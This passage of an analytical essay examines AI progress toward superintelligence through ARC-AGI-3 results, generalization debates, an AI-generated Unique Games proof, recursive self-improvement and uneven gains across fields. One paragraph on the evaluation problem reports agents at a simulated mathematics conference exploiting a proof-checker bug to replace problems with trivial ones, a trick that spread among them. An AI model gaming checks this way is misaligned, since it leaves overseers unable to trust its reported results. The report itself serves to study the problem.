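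At its "low" reasoning setting, GPT-6 Astra scored 17.5% on the standard setup and 98.0% on the adapted one, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The gap is mostly due to memory. The weights were the same in both setups, so the model could evidently work out the rules of nearly every game but kept losing them in the standard setup. The adapted setup contains no hints about the games, unlike the hand-made strategies that some researchers have given their agents.

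People playing a new game remember why they made their last move, so the adapted setup is probably the fairer comparison of learning ability. The standard setup also tests whether a model writes down the right information, which matters in any project too long to hold in memory at once. The choice of setup changes the ranking, since Fable 5.2 beats GPT-6.2 Astra on the standard setup but loses to it on the adapted one.

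On the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels and about half as many on average. ARC Prize found that once a frontier model understands a game, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. It had expected people to remain more efficient even after models could finish the games. However, GPT-6 Astra's best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 each, while participants received about $13 per game attempted and another $5 for each one they finished.

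### Whether practice explains the gains

Chollet's formula divides by priors, but an ARC score is not adjusted for them. A developer can therefore raise a model's score by training it on a million similar puzzles, which greatly increases its priors.

The Foundation believes that this happened with the first two tests, whether or not developers intended it. A model can repeatedly write new puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful reasoning. As evidence, the Foundation cites Gemini 3 Deep Think, whose reasoning referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)". ARC files assign those colours to those numbers, but the prompt had mentioned neither ARC nor the colours.

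ARC-AGI-3 is harder to prepare for because the Foundation deliberately made its private games different from the public ones. It also tested whether one program less than half as long as two separate solutions could solve both games, which would mean the games were probably too alike. Preparation can still help a lot when it suits the game. With a setup that researchers had built around a few public games, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another.

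High scores on the public ARC-AGI-3 games are weak evidence of generality, because anyone can study those games beforehand. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues reached about 99% with unchanged models by having them write each game's rules as a program and test it against what happened in the game. This shows how much a model's score depends on the procedure it follows.

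Purpose-built systems also did well in this year's ARC competition. In *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, Frieder (2026) used an open Qwen model on a single graphics card, without internet access, and scored 75.6% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-3. Frieder did not train the model on the test games, though one submission for each test used weights from extra reinforcement learning. Frieder attributes the results to many engineering choices combined, so much of the score reflects human work on one kind of test.

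Nobody outside the companies knows how many home-made games the frontier models were trained on. OpenAI's best standard score rose from 7.8% to 62.7% in less than two months, which would be unsurprising if it had trained GPT-6 on large numbers of such games. But practice on other games doesn't reveal the rules of a new one, so the model must have become better at finding rules, at least in small worlds of this kind. In Creus Castanyer and colleagues' experiment, training on games improved other reasoning, which suggests that some of the gain could extend beyond such worlds.

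Changing the test format gives a rough check on how far the ability to learn unfamiliar tasks carries over. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small and Claude Sonnet 5.5 have similar scores on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles (81.7% and 83.9%) but very different scores on the games (2.6% and 72.4%). Part of that gap may come from the setup, but it is hard to see how one general ability to learn unfamiliar things could account for both pairs of scores.

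Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, called Astra's performance impressive in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026) but said the key question is how robustly it can model unfamiliar worlds. He expects Astra to have many problems with open-ended tasks. ARC Prize accepts much of this. Its games have fixed rules, definite goals and no random events, and it doesn't regard a perfect score as proof of AGI.

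### Sutskever's superb learner

In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Ilya Sutskever said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He compared two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours, memorises every technique and becomes one of the best. The other practises for 100 hours and also does well. Most people would expect the second student to have the better career. Sutskever thinks today's models resemble the first, but with far more practice.

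Each person also lacks most human knowledge and learns at work, which is why he aims for a system that can learn any job. His superintelligence might resemble an extremely able, eager teenager who knows little but can learn to be a programmer or a doctor. Companies would release it before it was an expert. Copies would learn different jobs, and if their developer could combine what they had learned, the result might be superintelligent in practice even if it never improved its own design.

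Sutskever said this when the best commercial model solved well under half of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. A year later, models learn the rules of unfamiliar games in fewer moves than people. His claim therefore no longer holds for short tasks in a closed world, though it holds up much better for learning that has to last.

A model that masters a game during a session normally loses the skill when the session ends, because playing does not change its weights. Further training can change them, but it may damage older skills, a problem known as *catastrophic forgetting*. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues reduced the damage in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026). They showed one copy of a model a worked example of a new skill, then trained a second copy, which had not seen the example, to answer more like the first. The second copy learns from corrections to its own text, which is probably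 why it forgets less, as with the reinforcement learning that Huan and colleagues studied. The model trained this way learned several skills in a row, whereas a person in a new job learns thousands without anyone preparing examples.

Written notes are another way for a model to keep what it has learned after it runs out of room for its earlier reasoning. Frieder's agents, for example, keep files of confirmed rules, rejected ideas and useful scripts. Genewein and colleagues treat reusable notes, tools and proofs as a kind of cultural evolution for AI, and some researchers count this as continual learning. But notes are better suited to facts and procedures than to skills such as diagnosing rashes by sight, which people can't master by reading alone.

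The other half of Sutskever's complaint concerns the amount of data. Children hear perhaps 100 million words by the age of about 13, and Alibaba trained Qwen3 on 36 trillion tokens:

36 trillion ÷ 100 million = 360,000

The ratio is only a rough guide, because a token is somewhat less than a word, and children also learn from sight and touch and inherit a good deal from evolution. Sutskever said that evolution may explain why people see and move so well, but that people also quickly learn mathematics and programming, which are far too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them.

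Small experiments suggest that models can learn from much less data. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small network from scratch on the examples from about a thousand puzzles, with the test answers hidden. After an hour and a half of training, it solved 44% of the public evaluation puzzles in ARC-AGI-1 but only 7% of those in ARC-AGI-2. Faisal reports that another network trained from scratch, with 76 million weights, has since reached 35.7% on the ARC-AGI-2 public leaderboard. Both networks need very little data, but they can only solve ARC puzzles, so nobody has yet shown that a general system could learn from so little.

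### The abstraction barrier

Even a superb learner might only learn what people already understand. Genewein and colleagues call this possibility the "abstraction barrier", an idea that comes from one of them, Alexander Lerchner. It runs roughly as follows:

1. People formed concepts such as force by observing the world, proposing ideas and testing them.
2. Language models learn from text in which people have already turned those observations into concepts.
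3. Models can therefore recombine human concepts very well without having any way to form basic new ones.
4. Their abilities may then outgrow people's only in speed and memory.

In one thought experiment, a model is trained on as much text as a modern one, but only text from before Newton. It seems very unlikely that the model would reason its way to general relativity, but a scholar locked in a library in 1600 would probably not have found it either. Even Newton had decades of careful astronomical measurements to work from. The example shows the need for evidence at least as clearly as it shows a limit on machines.

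Chess also provides a counterexample to the claim that computation alone cannot discover new concepts. AlphaZero learned entirely from games against itself. Lisa Schut and colleagues later extracted concepts from its network that were missing from human games, and taught some of them to four grandmasters, who then solved more positions of the relevant kind. AlphaZero has no experience of the physical world, and few people think that it experiences anything. But it did learn in an environment that responded to its moves, so it supports the remedy Genewein and colleagues suggest, that AI should learn more through interaction.

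For concepts about nature, that remedy could be slow. An AI can propose a biological mechanism in seconds, but the cells needed to test it take days to grow. Progress towards ASI might therefore depend on the speed of experiments.

### Einstein's test and models from the past

Demis Hassabis has suggested testing for the missing ability by giving an AI only what Einstein knew in the early 1900s and seeing whether it produces general relativity. In 2025 he said the answer was clearly no.

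Much of the raw material for general relativity already existed. Bernhard Riemann had described curved spaces in 1854, and astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit departed slightly from Newton's predictions. Einstein noticed in 1907 that someone in free fall would not feel their own weight, and by 1915 he had turned this into a theory in which gravity is the curvature of space and time. An AI that did the same would have combined old ideas, but few people would call the result just a recombination.

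Researchers have begun to build models that could be given such a test. In December 2025, a group led from the University of Zurich announced Ranke-4B, a family of models with 4 billion weights, each trained from scratch on text up to a certain year, the earliest being 1913. In 2026, Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford released talkie, a model with 13 billion weights trained only on text published before 1931. Given a few examples of Python, a language invented about sixty years later, talkie could write some very short programs, mostly by making small changes to the examples.

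No language model trained only on text from before relativity has derived the theory. These models are too small for the failure to mean much, since models of the same size trained on modern text don't produce new physics either. Not enough old text survives to train a frontier model this way. Later knowledge also leaks into the training data through modern introductions and misdated books, so even a success would be open to doubt.

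### Whether a new construction is a new concept

Testing an AI on an unsolved problem avoids the risk of leaked answers, because the solution isn't in any training data. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot had proposed in 2002, along with a version that the proof checker Lean can verify.

A unique game is a colouring puzzle in which each rule links two points, and the colour of one determines the colour of the other. If some colouring obeys every rule, it is easy to find by trying each colour at one point and following the consequences. Khot conjectured that the puzzle becomes extremely hard once a few rules have to fail. According to the conjecture, with enough colours, even telling whether a colouring can obey 99% of the rules or at most 1% is NP-hard, so no efficient method exists unless P equals NP. If true, this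 would settle the limits of many practical methods. For example, an efficient method can split a network into two parts and always cut at least 87.8% as many links as the best split, and the conjecture implies that guaranteeing even slightly more is NP-hard.

Such a proof usually needs a construction that turns every case of a problem already known to be hard into a unique game. According to Scott Aaronson's blog post *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026), Dana Moshkovitz said that the AI's proof introduces a completely new one. She had worked on the conjecture for years and knows the earlier attempts well, so her opinion is good evidence that the model did more than assemble published techniques.

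Whether it formed a new concept is less clear. Genewein and colleagues use the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden's three levels of creativity. *Combinational* creativity joins familiar ideas in unfamiliar ways, *exploratory* creativity finds something new within an existing framework, and *transformative* creativity changes the framework. They place AI's theorem-proving mainly in the first two levels. The Unique Games proof seems to belong in those levels too, because Khot had supplied the question, the definitions and the standard for success.

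But an old question can produce a new concept. Évariste Galois developed the idea of a group while working on the very old question of which equations can be solved by a formula. Mathematicians and physicists now use groups for problems that have nothing to do with equations, which is the main reason to call the idea a concept and not just a clever step in a proof. After two months, it is too soon to know whether the new construction will also be useful for other problems. Lean can verify that a definition works in the proof, but not that it will be useful elsewhere.

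The proof is evidence against the strictest version of the abstraction barrier, in which a model trained on human work can only rearrange that work. It is weak evidence about whether models can form concepts that depend on observation, because the proof required no experiments. The model also did not have to decide that the conjecture was worth proving.

The ARC Prize Foundation plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027. Faisal reports that it will target the "invention gap", meaning tasks that require new ideas. Its designers will need a way to score ideas they haven't had themselves. They could score what an idea achieves, as mathematicians do with a proof, but that works only where people can agree in advance on what counts as success.

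## Whether automating AI research would raise ability in every field

In AI research, people can often agree in advance on what counts as success. A researcher with an idea for a better training method can use it to train a small model, then compare that model with one trained the old way. The work also involves a lot of programming, which models already do very well. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* treats substantial automation as a near-term possibility partly because much of the work, from speeding up software to testing changes in training, amounts to software engineering.

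Many forecasters regard AI research as a skill that leads to others, because a model that gets better at it might help build models that are better at chemistry, law and AI research itself. Good and Chalmers based their arguments on this loop, now usually called *recursive self-improvement*. Chalmers left open how far skill in AI design would bring other skills with it.

### How research skill could reach other fields

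Automating AI research could raise ability across fields most directly by producing better general models. If an automated researcher finds a network design that learns more from the same text, the next model should improve in every field the text covers. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, describes most AI methods in *Perplexity and Intelligence* as ways of harnessing the intelligence that comes from one simple process, pretraining. If he is right, improving pretraining helps everything built on it. But the gain may be small in fields with few written records, and reinforcement learning will still favour work that developers know how to score.

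AI research could also make it cheaper to train a separate model for each field. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better chips and algorithms cut the computing cost of a fixed AI workload by at least a factor of four each year. At that rate, a workload that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. Their estimate is for running models, but training gets cheaper for the same reasons.

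Data may not get cheaper as fast as computing. Suppose a specialist legal model needs $10 million of computing and $5 million of work by lawyers, who write the examples and grade the answers. After three years the computing costs about $160,000 but the lawyers still cost $5 million, so the total has fallen by only about two-thirds, and cheaper computing can reduce it very little further.

Finally, more efficient software lets a company run more copies of a model, or run them faster, and assign some to medicine and others to law. Genewein and colleagues cite a rough estimate that the number of AIs that could run might grow 25-fold a year. Extra copies and speed increase the work done in each field without making any one copy more able. As with the 10,000 agents that worked on Navier–Stokes, this helps most where someone can recognise a good result and least where every copy makes the same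 mistake.

### Improvement through designs, data and cooperation

Genewein and colleagues distinguish three kinds of recursive improvement, which they compare with the ways in which people became more capable:

- *Genetic* improvement changes the design of AI systems, including their code and chips. People's genes change slowly, but an AI can rewrite code in minutes, so this kind could matter much more for AI than it has for people since our species appeared.
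- *Memetic* improvement works through data. An AI spends effort on a proof, a program or a simulator, which later systems can use or train on. AlphaZero became superhuman this way while its design stayed fixed.
- *Cooperative* improvement works through division of labour. Specialists use fewer resources, and the group spends the savings on further growth and specialisation. Einstein could not have derived general relativity if he had also had to farm or hunt for his food.

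Improvements in network design would probably help in the most fields, because a network that learns more efficiently can usually do so from many kinds of data. Data is more specific to its field. A million new proofs should help with mathematics but may do little for medical diagnosis, although a good simulator or search tool could help in several sciences. Cooperation among AIs adds ability only in fields where the group has real specialists, which today's AI groups often lack.

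### Effective compute and the rising cost of ideas

*Effective compute* combines computing power with the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. If a new algorithm needs half as much computing power for the same result, effective compute doubles without any new chips. At the growth rates Genewein and colleagues use (1.5 × 2.5 × 3), effective compute rises roughly tenfold a year.

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, found that research productivity tends to fall as a field matures. Keeping up Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, now takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s. If the same happens in AI research, progress could slow even as more researchers join.

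A company can add artificial researchers much faster than a university can train human ones. At tenfold growth a year, the time it takes to be able to run 18 times as many copies at the same efficiency per researcher is

log 18 ÷ log 10 = 1.26 years.

Part of that growth comes from buying more chips, so the cost would rise. With spending held constant, effective compute grows 1.5 × 3 = 4.5-fold a year, and the same increase takes about 1.9 years. Both periods are far shorter than the four decades over which the chip industry needed its extra researchers. But AI research is also moving faster than chip research did, so the difficulty of finding new ideas may rise faster too. More copies also do not by themselves provide the computing power for more experiments.

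Whether the loop speeds up depends on how quickly the work gets harder. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and the first doubling of software efficiency takes 12 months. The laboratory can then run twice as many researchers. If the next doubling needs 1.5 times as much work, it takes 1.5/2 = 0.75 times as long, or 9 months, and the one after that takes just under 7. If the pattern continued, infinitely many doublings would fit into

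12 ÷ (1 − 0.75) = 48 months.

This is *hyperbolic growth*, in which the growth rate keeps rising, and it is the mathematical meaning of a "singularity". If each doubling instead needs three times as much work as the last, the doublings take 12, 18 and 27 months, and progress slows even though the number of researchers keeps growing.

The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that such growth could last. Besides the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, *Against the singularity hypothesis* cites bottlenecks and physical limits on resources. He also argues that exponential growth in computing power has often brought only linear gains in performance, as in chess. Genewein and colleagues agree that sustained hyperbolic growth is a strong assumption. They expect frictions to turn it into an S-shaped curve long before any singularity, but do not know when.

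Thorstad's objection is a strong argument against endless acceleration, but ASI needs only a limited rise above human level, and growth that follows an S-shaped curve could reach that level before flattening. To rule out ASI, someone would have to show that growth stops before that level, or that it stops in most fields while continuing in AI research.

### How well AI does AI research

A researcher has to decide which experiments to run and what the results mean, and programming ability alone does not ensure good choices. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this judgement on eight research tasks, such as selecting data for pretraining or defending a model against hostile prompts. The model under test only described experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, ran the experiments on a single H100 AI chip. Each attempt could use up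 to 40 hours of chip time and last up to five days. Twenty-four experts also attempted the tasks under the same conditions, with at least two on each task, and the best human attempt served as the standard.

The main measure is the *compute multiplier*. If the expert needs 40 hours to reach a score that the model reaches in 20, the multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, 2.3 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). Its attempts cost $282 each on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert. The multiplier of the best models doubled about every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled every 3 months since.

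The quality of the final results has improved much more steadily, doubling every 14.6 months with no clear acceleration. The two measures can differ because late gains take a lot of computing. Suppose an expert scores 90 after 20 hours and 100 after 40, and a model is always 10 points ahead. The model reaches 100 in half the time, which gives a multiplier of 2, but its final score is only 10% higher. A rapidly rising multiplier therefore doesn't mean discoveries are improving at the same rate.

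The tasks also had a clear score, which researchers often lack. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though with so few tasks the drop was not statistically significant. The experts did not try this harder version, so the result does not show how the model would have compared with them.

A third limit concerns new ideas. The researchers had another model classify 540 of the final submissions, and it found that none had a major component that was new to the published literature. None of the human submissions did either. Of those, 20% followed an existing recipe, 72% combined known parts and 8% changed a known part. Combining methods that already work may be sensible with only a few days and one chip.

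Jaffe and Sherburn also checked about 1,600 experiments, including failed and rejected ones, from the most successful tenth of attempts and found no new component in them either. They attribute the models' progress mainly to tuning settings and adapting known methods, and warn that progress may slow if further gains require new ideas.

Agents did badly when they had to decide for themselves what would answer a question. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two unpublished papers and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. The agent had six days, $3,000 for running the model, further credit for experiments and full internet access. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded its work as they would a conference submission. One attempt scored 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

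The agents did all the engineering without help, and their initial ideas were close to the authors' own. But they tested those ideas on small or artificial datasets, treated weak negative results as real findings, and dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours. When AI reviewers pointed out the flaws, the agents mostly added caveats instead of redesigning the experiments. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unused. An attempt at one of the questions with GPT-5.6 Sol went similarly. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, which may have counted against the papers. Two papers are also a very small sample.

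Both studies included Opus 4.8. Its multiplier on *TasteVal* was 0.84, close to the best expert's, but its papers in the other study were far from publishable. It was therefore almost as good as an expert at improving a given number and much worse at deciding what to measure. Newer models may have narrowed this gap, but nobody has repeated the test on unpublished papers with Opus 5.5. Epoch AI has listed more than sixty tasks in AI research, with a rating from 0 to 5 for how far AI automates each. This makes it easier to see when people still have to do one part of the work while AI does the rest.

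### What OpenAI's prediction record measures

If AI were already speeding up AI research, models should be improving faster. In November 2026 Pachocki published measurements of how well 13 OpenAI models since GPT-3.5 predict text after pretraining. The measure is the *loss*, the average of −log p, where p is the probability that a model gave to each token that came next, so a lower loss means better prediction. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed these measurements for METR, a group that evaluates AI models, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*.

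The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February 2026, seven times as fast. With natural logarithms, this means the typical probability given to the right token rose by about 2% a year before the change and 17% a year after it.

Several causes could explain the break. A LessWrong user argues in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied all the human research accumulated in that time at once. A single model released around March would then account for much of the jump, without any help from automated researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the curve's shape comes from how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that the test dataset was small.

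The record is also weak evidence about other fields, because OpenAI measured the loss on its own code. A model might predict code better because its developers found better code to train it on, which would not help it diagnose a rash. Testing other subjects too would not solve this if OpenAI published only an average. If the text were 90% code and 10% law, and the loss fell by 0.2 on code but rose by 0.1 on law, the average would still fall by 0.17. Separate figures for medicine, law and other subjects would be much more informative.

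Pretraining loss also does not measure gains from reinforcement learning, as Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which includes a similar record from Anthropic. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference in scores came from reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz likewise observes that the loss hardly changed in the almost three years from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, while the models became far more useful.

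Next-token prediction also seems able to improve faster than broader ability, since the loss broke its trend in 2026 while broader capability indexes did not. To explain this, METR researchers suggest that models differ in how well they use a long series of output tokens, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). If so, a model could become much better at guessing the next token but only somewhat better at long reasoning.

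Progress on the indexes has sped up before, and the cause may have been the same each time. Epoch AI found faster progress on three of four capability measures and linked it to reasoning models. The blogger nostalgebraist argues in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that the pace of progress roughly doubled at OpenAI in 2024 and at Anthropic in late 2025. Each company may have sped up once, when it began large-scale training in reasoning, so Anthropic's acceleration need not have come from AI doing the company's research.

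### From an automated coder to superintelligence

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, describes a sequence of milestones:

| Milestone | What the AI can do |
|---|---|
| Automated coder | all the programming at a leading AI company |
| Superhuman AI researcher | all of the company's AI research, replacing even its best people |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | AI research at a level far above the best human researcher |
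| Top-expert-dominating AI | virtually all cognitive tasks at least as well as the top human experts |
| ASI | virtually all cognitive tasks far better than the best humans |

In the group's November 2026 update, every author thought that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slowed development substantially. They put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35% to 65%. Previously, even the author with the earliest forecast for automated research gave it only an even chance of arriving before 2029. Their main new evidence was an estimate that AI was already speeding up research at one company.

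The forecast assumes that skill in AI research will quickly spread to almost every other field. If a superhuman researcher arrives in mid-2027, AI has about six months to match top experts in law, medicine and management before 2028. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think that today's pretrained models may already be good enough to become superhuman AI researchers with further training. Such a researcher could then "most likely build even smarter AIs". It would need to know how to build a system that is good at law, but wouldn't need to be good at law itself.

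This assumption can be hard to see in forecasts that use a single capability score. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their results into the group's model, which links research judgement to the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), the median date for ASI moved from mid-2030 to late 2028, and the chance of ASI before 2030 rose from 46% to 69%. The chance that better research judgement alone would make progress keep accelerating rose from 51% to 88%. Jaffe and Sherburn call these figures naive extrapolations because they depend on the recent trend continuing and on untested parts of research, such as choosing problems, improving just as fast.

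The ECI combines many subjects into one number, so it cannot show whether an AI has improved at research but not at medicine. The same data suggest that such uneven improvement is possible. Before GPT-5.2, the compute multiplier doubled with every 15.7 points on the index, and since then it has doubled with every 4.6. Research judgement has therefore improved faster than average ability would have predicted, though this may be partly because the multiplier exaggerates small improvements in the final result.

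### Waiting for experiments

Artificial researchers may think much faster than people, but they still have to wait for experiments to finish. If a project spends 80% of its time on training runs and 20% on thinking and programming, infinitely fast researchers would make it only 1/0.8 = 1.25 times as fast. Genewein and colleagues add that experiments may need to grow as research advances, and that making better chips takes physical work that software can't speed up indefinitely.

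Better judgement can reduce the waiting by making each experiment more useful, which the compute multiplier measures. More thinking between experiments may also help. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 think for longer, it appeared 1.38 times as efficient, though the interval of 0.86 to 2.18 is also consistent with no improvement. A researcher who can predict a result doesn't need to run the experiment. On this test, models have closed about half the gap between a simple guess and the best possible prediction, and at the present rate they would close 90% of it by late 2030.

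In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Davidson divides the loop into three stages: better AI does more research work, more work adds to the total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. Davidson thinks AI has already roughly doubled the speed of progress without a shortage of computing power for experiments. If that is right, the strongest claims about this bottleneck are wrong, but a shortage could still appear later, when AI does more of the work.

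Some improvements also work only in very large models. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of a new design that makes training 1.1 times as efficient in a small run and 4 times as efficient in a run with 100,000 times as much computing power. A laboratory with a fixed stock of chips could never use the larger gain. Davidson concludes that the effect is probably small, given how companies are likely to measure progress, but wants them to publish the data that would settle the question.

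Human researchers can also remain a bottleneck. Jaffe and Sherburn apply an economic model by Tom Cunningham and colleagues. In this model, algorithmic progress can sustain itself only if research effort rises by about 17% for each point on the ECI. Reported productivity gains suggest a rise of only about 9%. If AI ran the whole laboratory, adding better experimental judgement would be enough to close the gap across most of the model's plausible range. If a third of the research budget still went to human researchers, better judgement would be enough only in the upper half of that range, and not at all once experiments took more than about 30% of the budget.

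Ho and Whitfill, writing for Epoch AI, argue that this debate rests on weaker data than most people realise, and that experiments would be the best way to improve it. For example, a company could give similar research teams different amounts of computing power and compare their progress. Even a clear answer for AI research would not apply to every field. A training run may take weeks, but using a better AI to design a drug would not shorten a trial that follows patients for five years.

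### The evaluation problem

Recursive improvement requires some way to tell whether each new AI system is better than the last. Genewein and colleagues think the *evaluation problem*, which includes the lack of a scalable test for general ability above human level, could be one of the most serious practical obstacles. Once models surpass people, nobody can compare their answers with human ones, and human judges are too slow to check everything.

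This problem could also determine which abilities improve. Suppose an AI laboratory tries 1,000 changes to its training method and keeps those that raise scores in mathematics and programming. Its models might get better or worse at negotiation, and the laboratory would have no reason to reject changes that made them worse. Repeating the process many times could produce a model that was excellent at AI research but no better at negotiation than the first one.

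One possible solution is to automate the tests by having AI systems compete against one another or write problems for others to solve. Genewein and colleagues also suggest judging AI by its progress on open-ended goals such as scientific discovery. Such goals would require many abilities, but discoveries are rare, so the feedback would be slow and noisy. It is still unclear how to turn either approach into a practical test of general intelligence.

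Automated tests also invite cheating. Genewein and colleagues describe a 2026 case study in which a group of agents tried to prove increasingly hard conjectures at a simulated mathematics conference. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and the trick soon spread to other agents. Some agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott, but they had no power to stop it. The researchers who ran the study think that giving such agents a way to punish cheats or call in a person could have contained the cheating.

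## How evenly AI abilities have grown across fields

If a laboratory keeps only the changes that raise its models' scores in mathematics and programming, the models may lag in other fields. Scores from 2025 and 2026 are uneven across fields. Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) reports that Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, called Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, or "jagged AGI". In the table, a dash marks a missing figure.

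| Field | Measure | Human comparison | Earlier score | Latest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | research problems | experts had solved the February problems, but not the October ones | at least 5 of 10 (February 2026) | solutions or progress on 372 of about 4,000 (October 2026) |
| Theoretical physics | unpublished research calculations | about a day or less each for an expert | – | 49 of 50 (October 2026) |
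| Diagnosis | very hard medical cases | 36% for generalist doctors with reference materials | 85.5% (June 2025) | 83% (October 2026) |
| Freelance work | projects done at least as well as a professional did them | the professional's work is the standard | 2.5% (October 2025) | 41.3% (November 2026) |
| Work at a research group | share of the employer's criteria met | 100% is the standard for staff | 65% (October 2026) | 82% (November 2026) |
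| Robotics | Ember-0 benchmark | – | 20% (previous best) | 41% (November 2026) |
| Social judgement at work | GDPx "alignment" tasks, many about permission and privacy | – | 9.3% (previous best) | 37.6% (November 2026) |

Percentages from different rows are not comparable. Progress on 372 of 4,000 open mathematics problems is a success rate of 9.3%, the same as the previous best score on the social tasks. The mathematics result is beyond any human mathematician, because nobody had solved those problems, while the social score means that a model usually failed at things an office expects of a new employee.

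### What lies behind the scores

In mathematics, tests have become harder as models have improved. The ten First Proof problems of February 2026 came from experts who had already solved them, and OpenAI, in *First Proof submissions*, judged at least five of its model's proofs likely to be correct. By August, a version of GPT-6 Astra had produced new results on ten problems of interest to specialists. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* puts their cost at roughly $2,000 in tokens, or $200 each. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* then reported 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of extremely hard problems with known answers, leaving little room for improvement. For the October release, OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, according to Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026). Retraction Watch reported that OpenAI posted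 722 manuscripts and withdrew three the next day over a sign error.

GPT-6 Astra got the physics score at an average cost of under $3 per problem. Chandra and colleagues (2026) first marked several of its answers wrong in *TheoPhysEval*, then found that the mistakes were in the human solutions. All 50 calculations were well defined, so a physicist had already found a question with a clear answer. Mowshowitz notes that Fable 5.2 has also solved two open problems in theoretical physics.

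The diagnosis score has hardly moved since 2025. Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, works through a simulated case by asking questions and ordering tests. In June 2025 Microsoft compared it with doctors who had no reference materials, and they got 20% of the cases right. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* reports an October 2026 study in which doctors could look things up and got 36%. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the doctors 47%. The newer comparison is fairer, and the AI is still far ahead. But a simulated patient answers every question clearly, and the doctors were generalists working on cases that a hospital would often send to a specialist.

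AI performance has changed most on freelance work. For the Remote Labor Index, Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety collected real projects in fields such as design, architecture and data analysis. The median project had taken a professional about 11.5 hours and was worth $200. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports a score of 41.3% for Fable and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, so the latest figure depends heavily on one model. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, note that these projects are well defined and fairly self-contained. A high score would show that AI can complete a commission, but not that it can replace an architect who discusses the project with the client and changes it halfway through.

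The last two rows are the least certain. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, reports both scores for GPT-6.2 Astra. The social tasks come from GDPx, a benchmark by the research firm SemiAnalysis, which says much of Astra's gain came from healthcare and insurance tasks where it asked permission before acting and kept personal data private. Negotiating, teaching or calming an angry customer may need quite different skills. The previous best score was Fable 5.2's, another November model, so the jump reflects a difference between two companies' models more than growth over time. Mowshowitz also doubts the measure, and finds that Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what its user wants.

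### Epoch AI's test of its own work

Most of these tests were made by people who wanted tasks that are easy to grade. Epoch AI instead gave models some of its employees' regular tasks, from designing graphics to planning experiments, and marked the results by the criteria it uses for staff. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reported that none of six models met the standard for staff on any task, though two Claude models reached the level Epoch expects of a contractor at analysing a data centre. Fable 5.2 met 82% of the criteria on average and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

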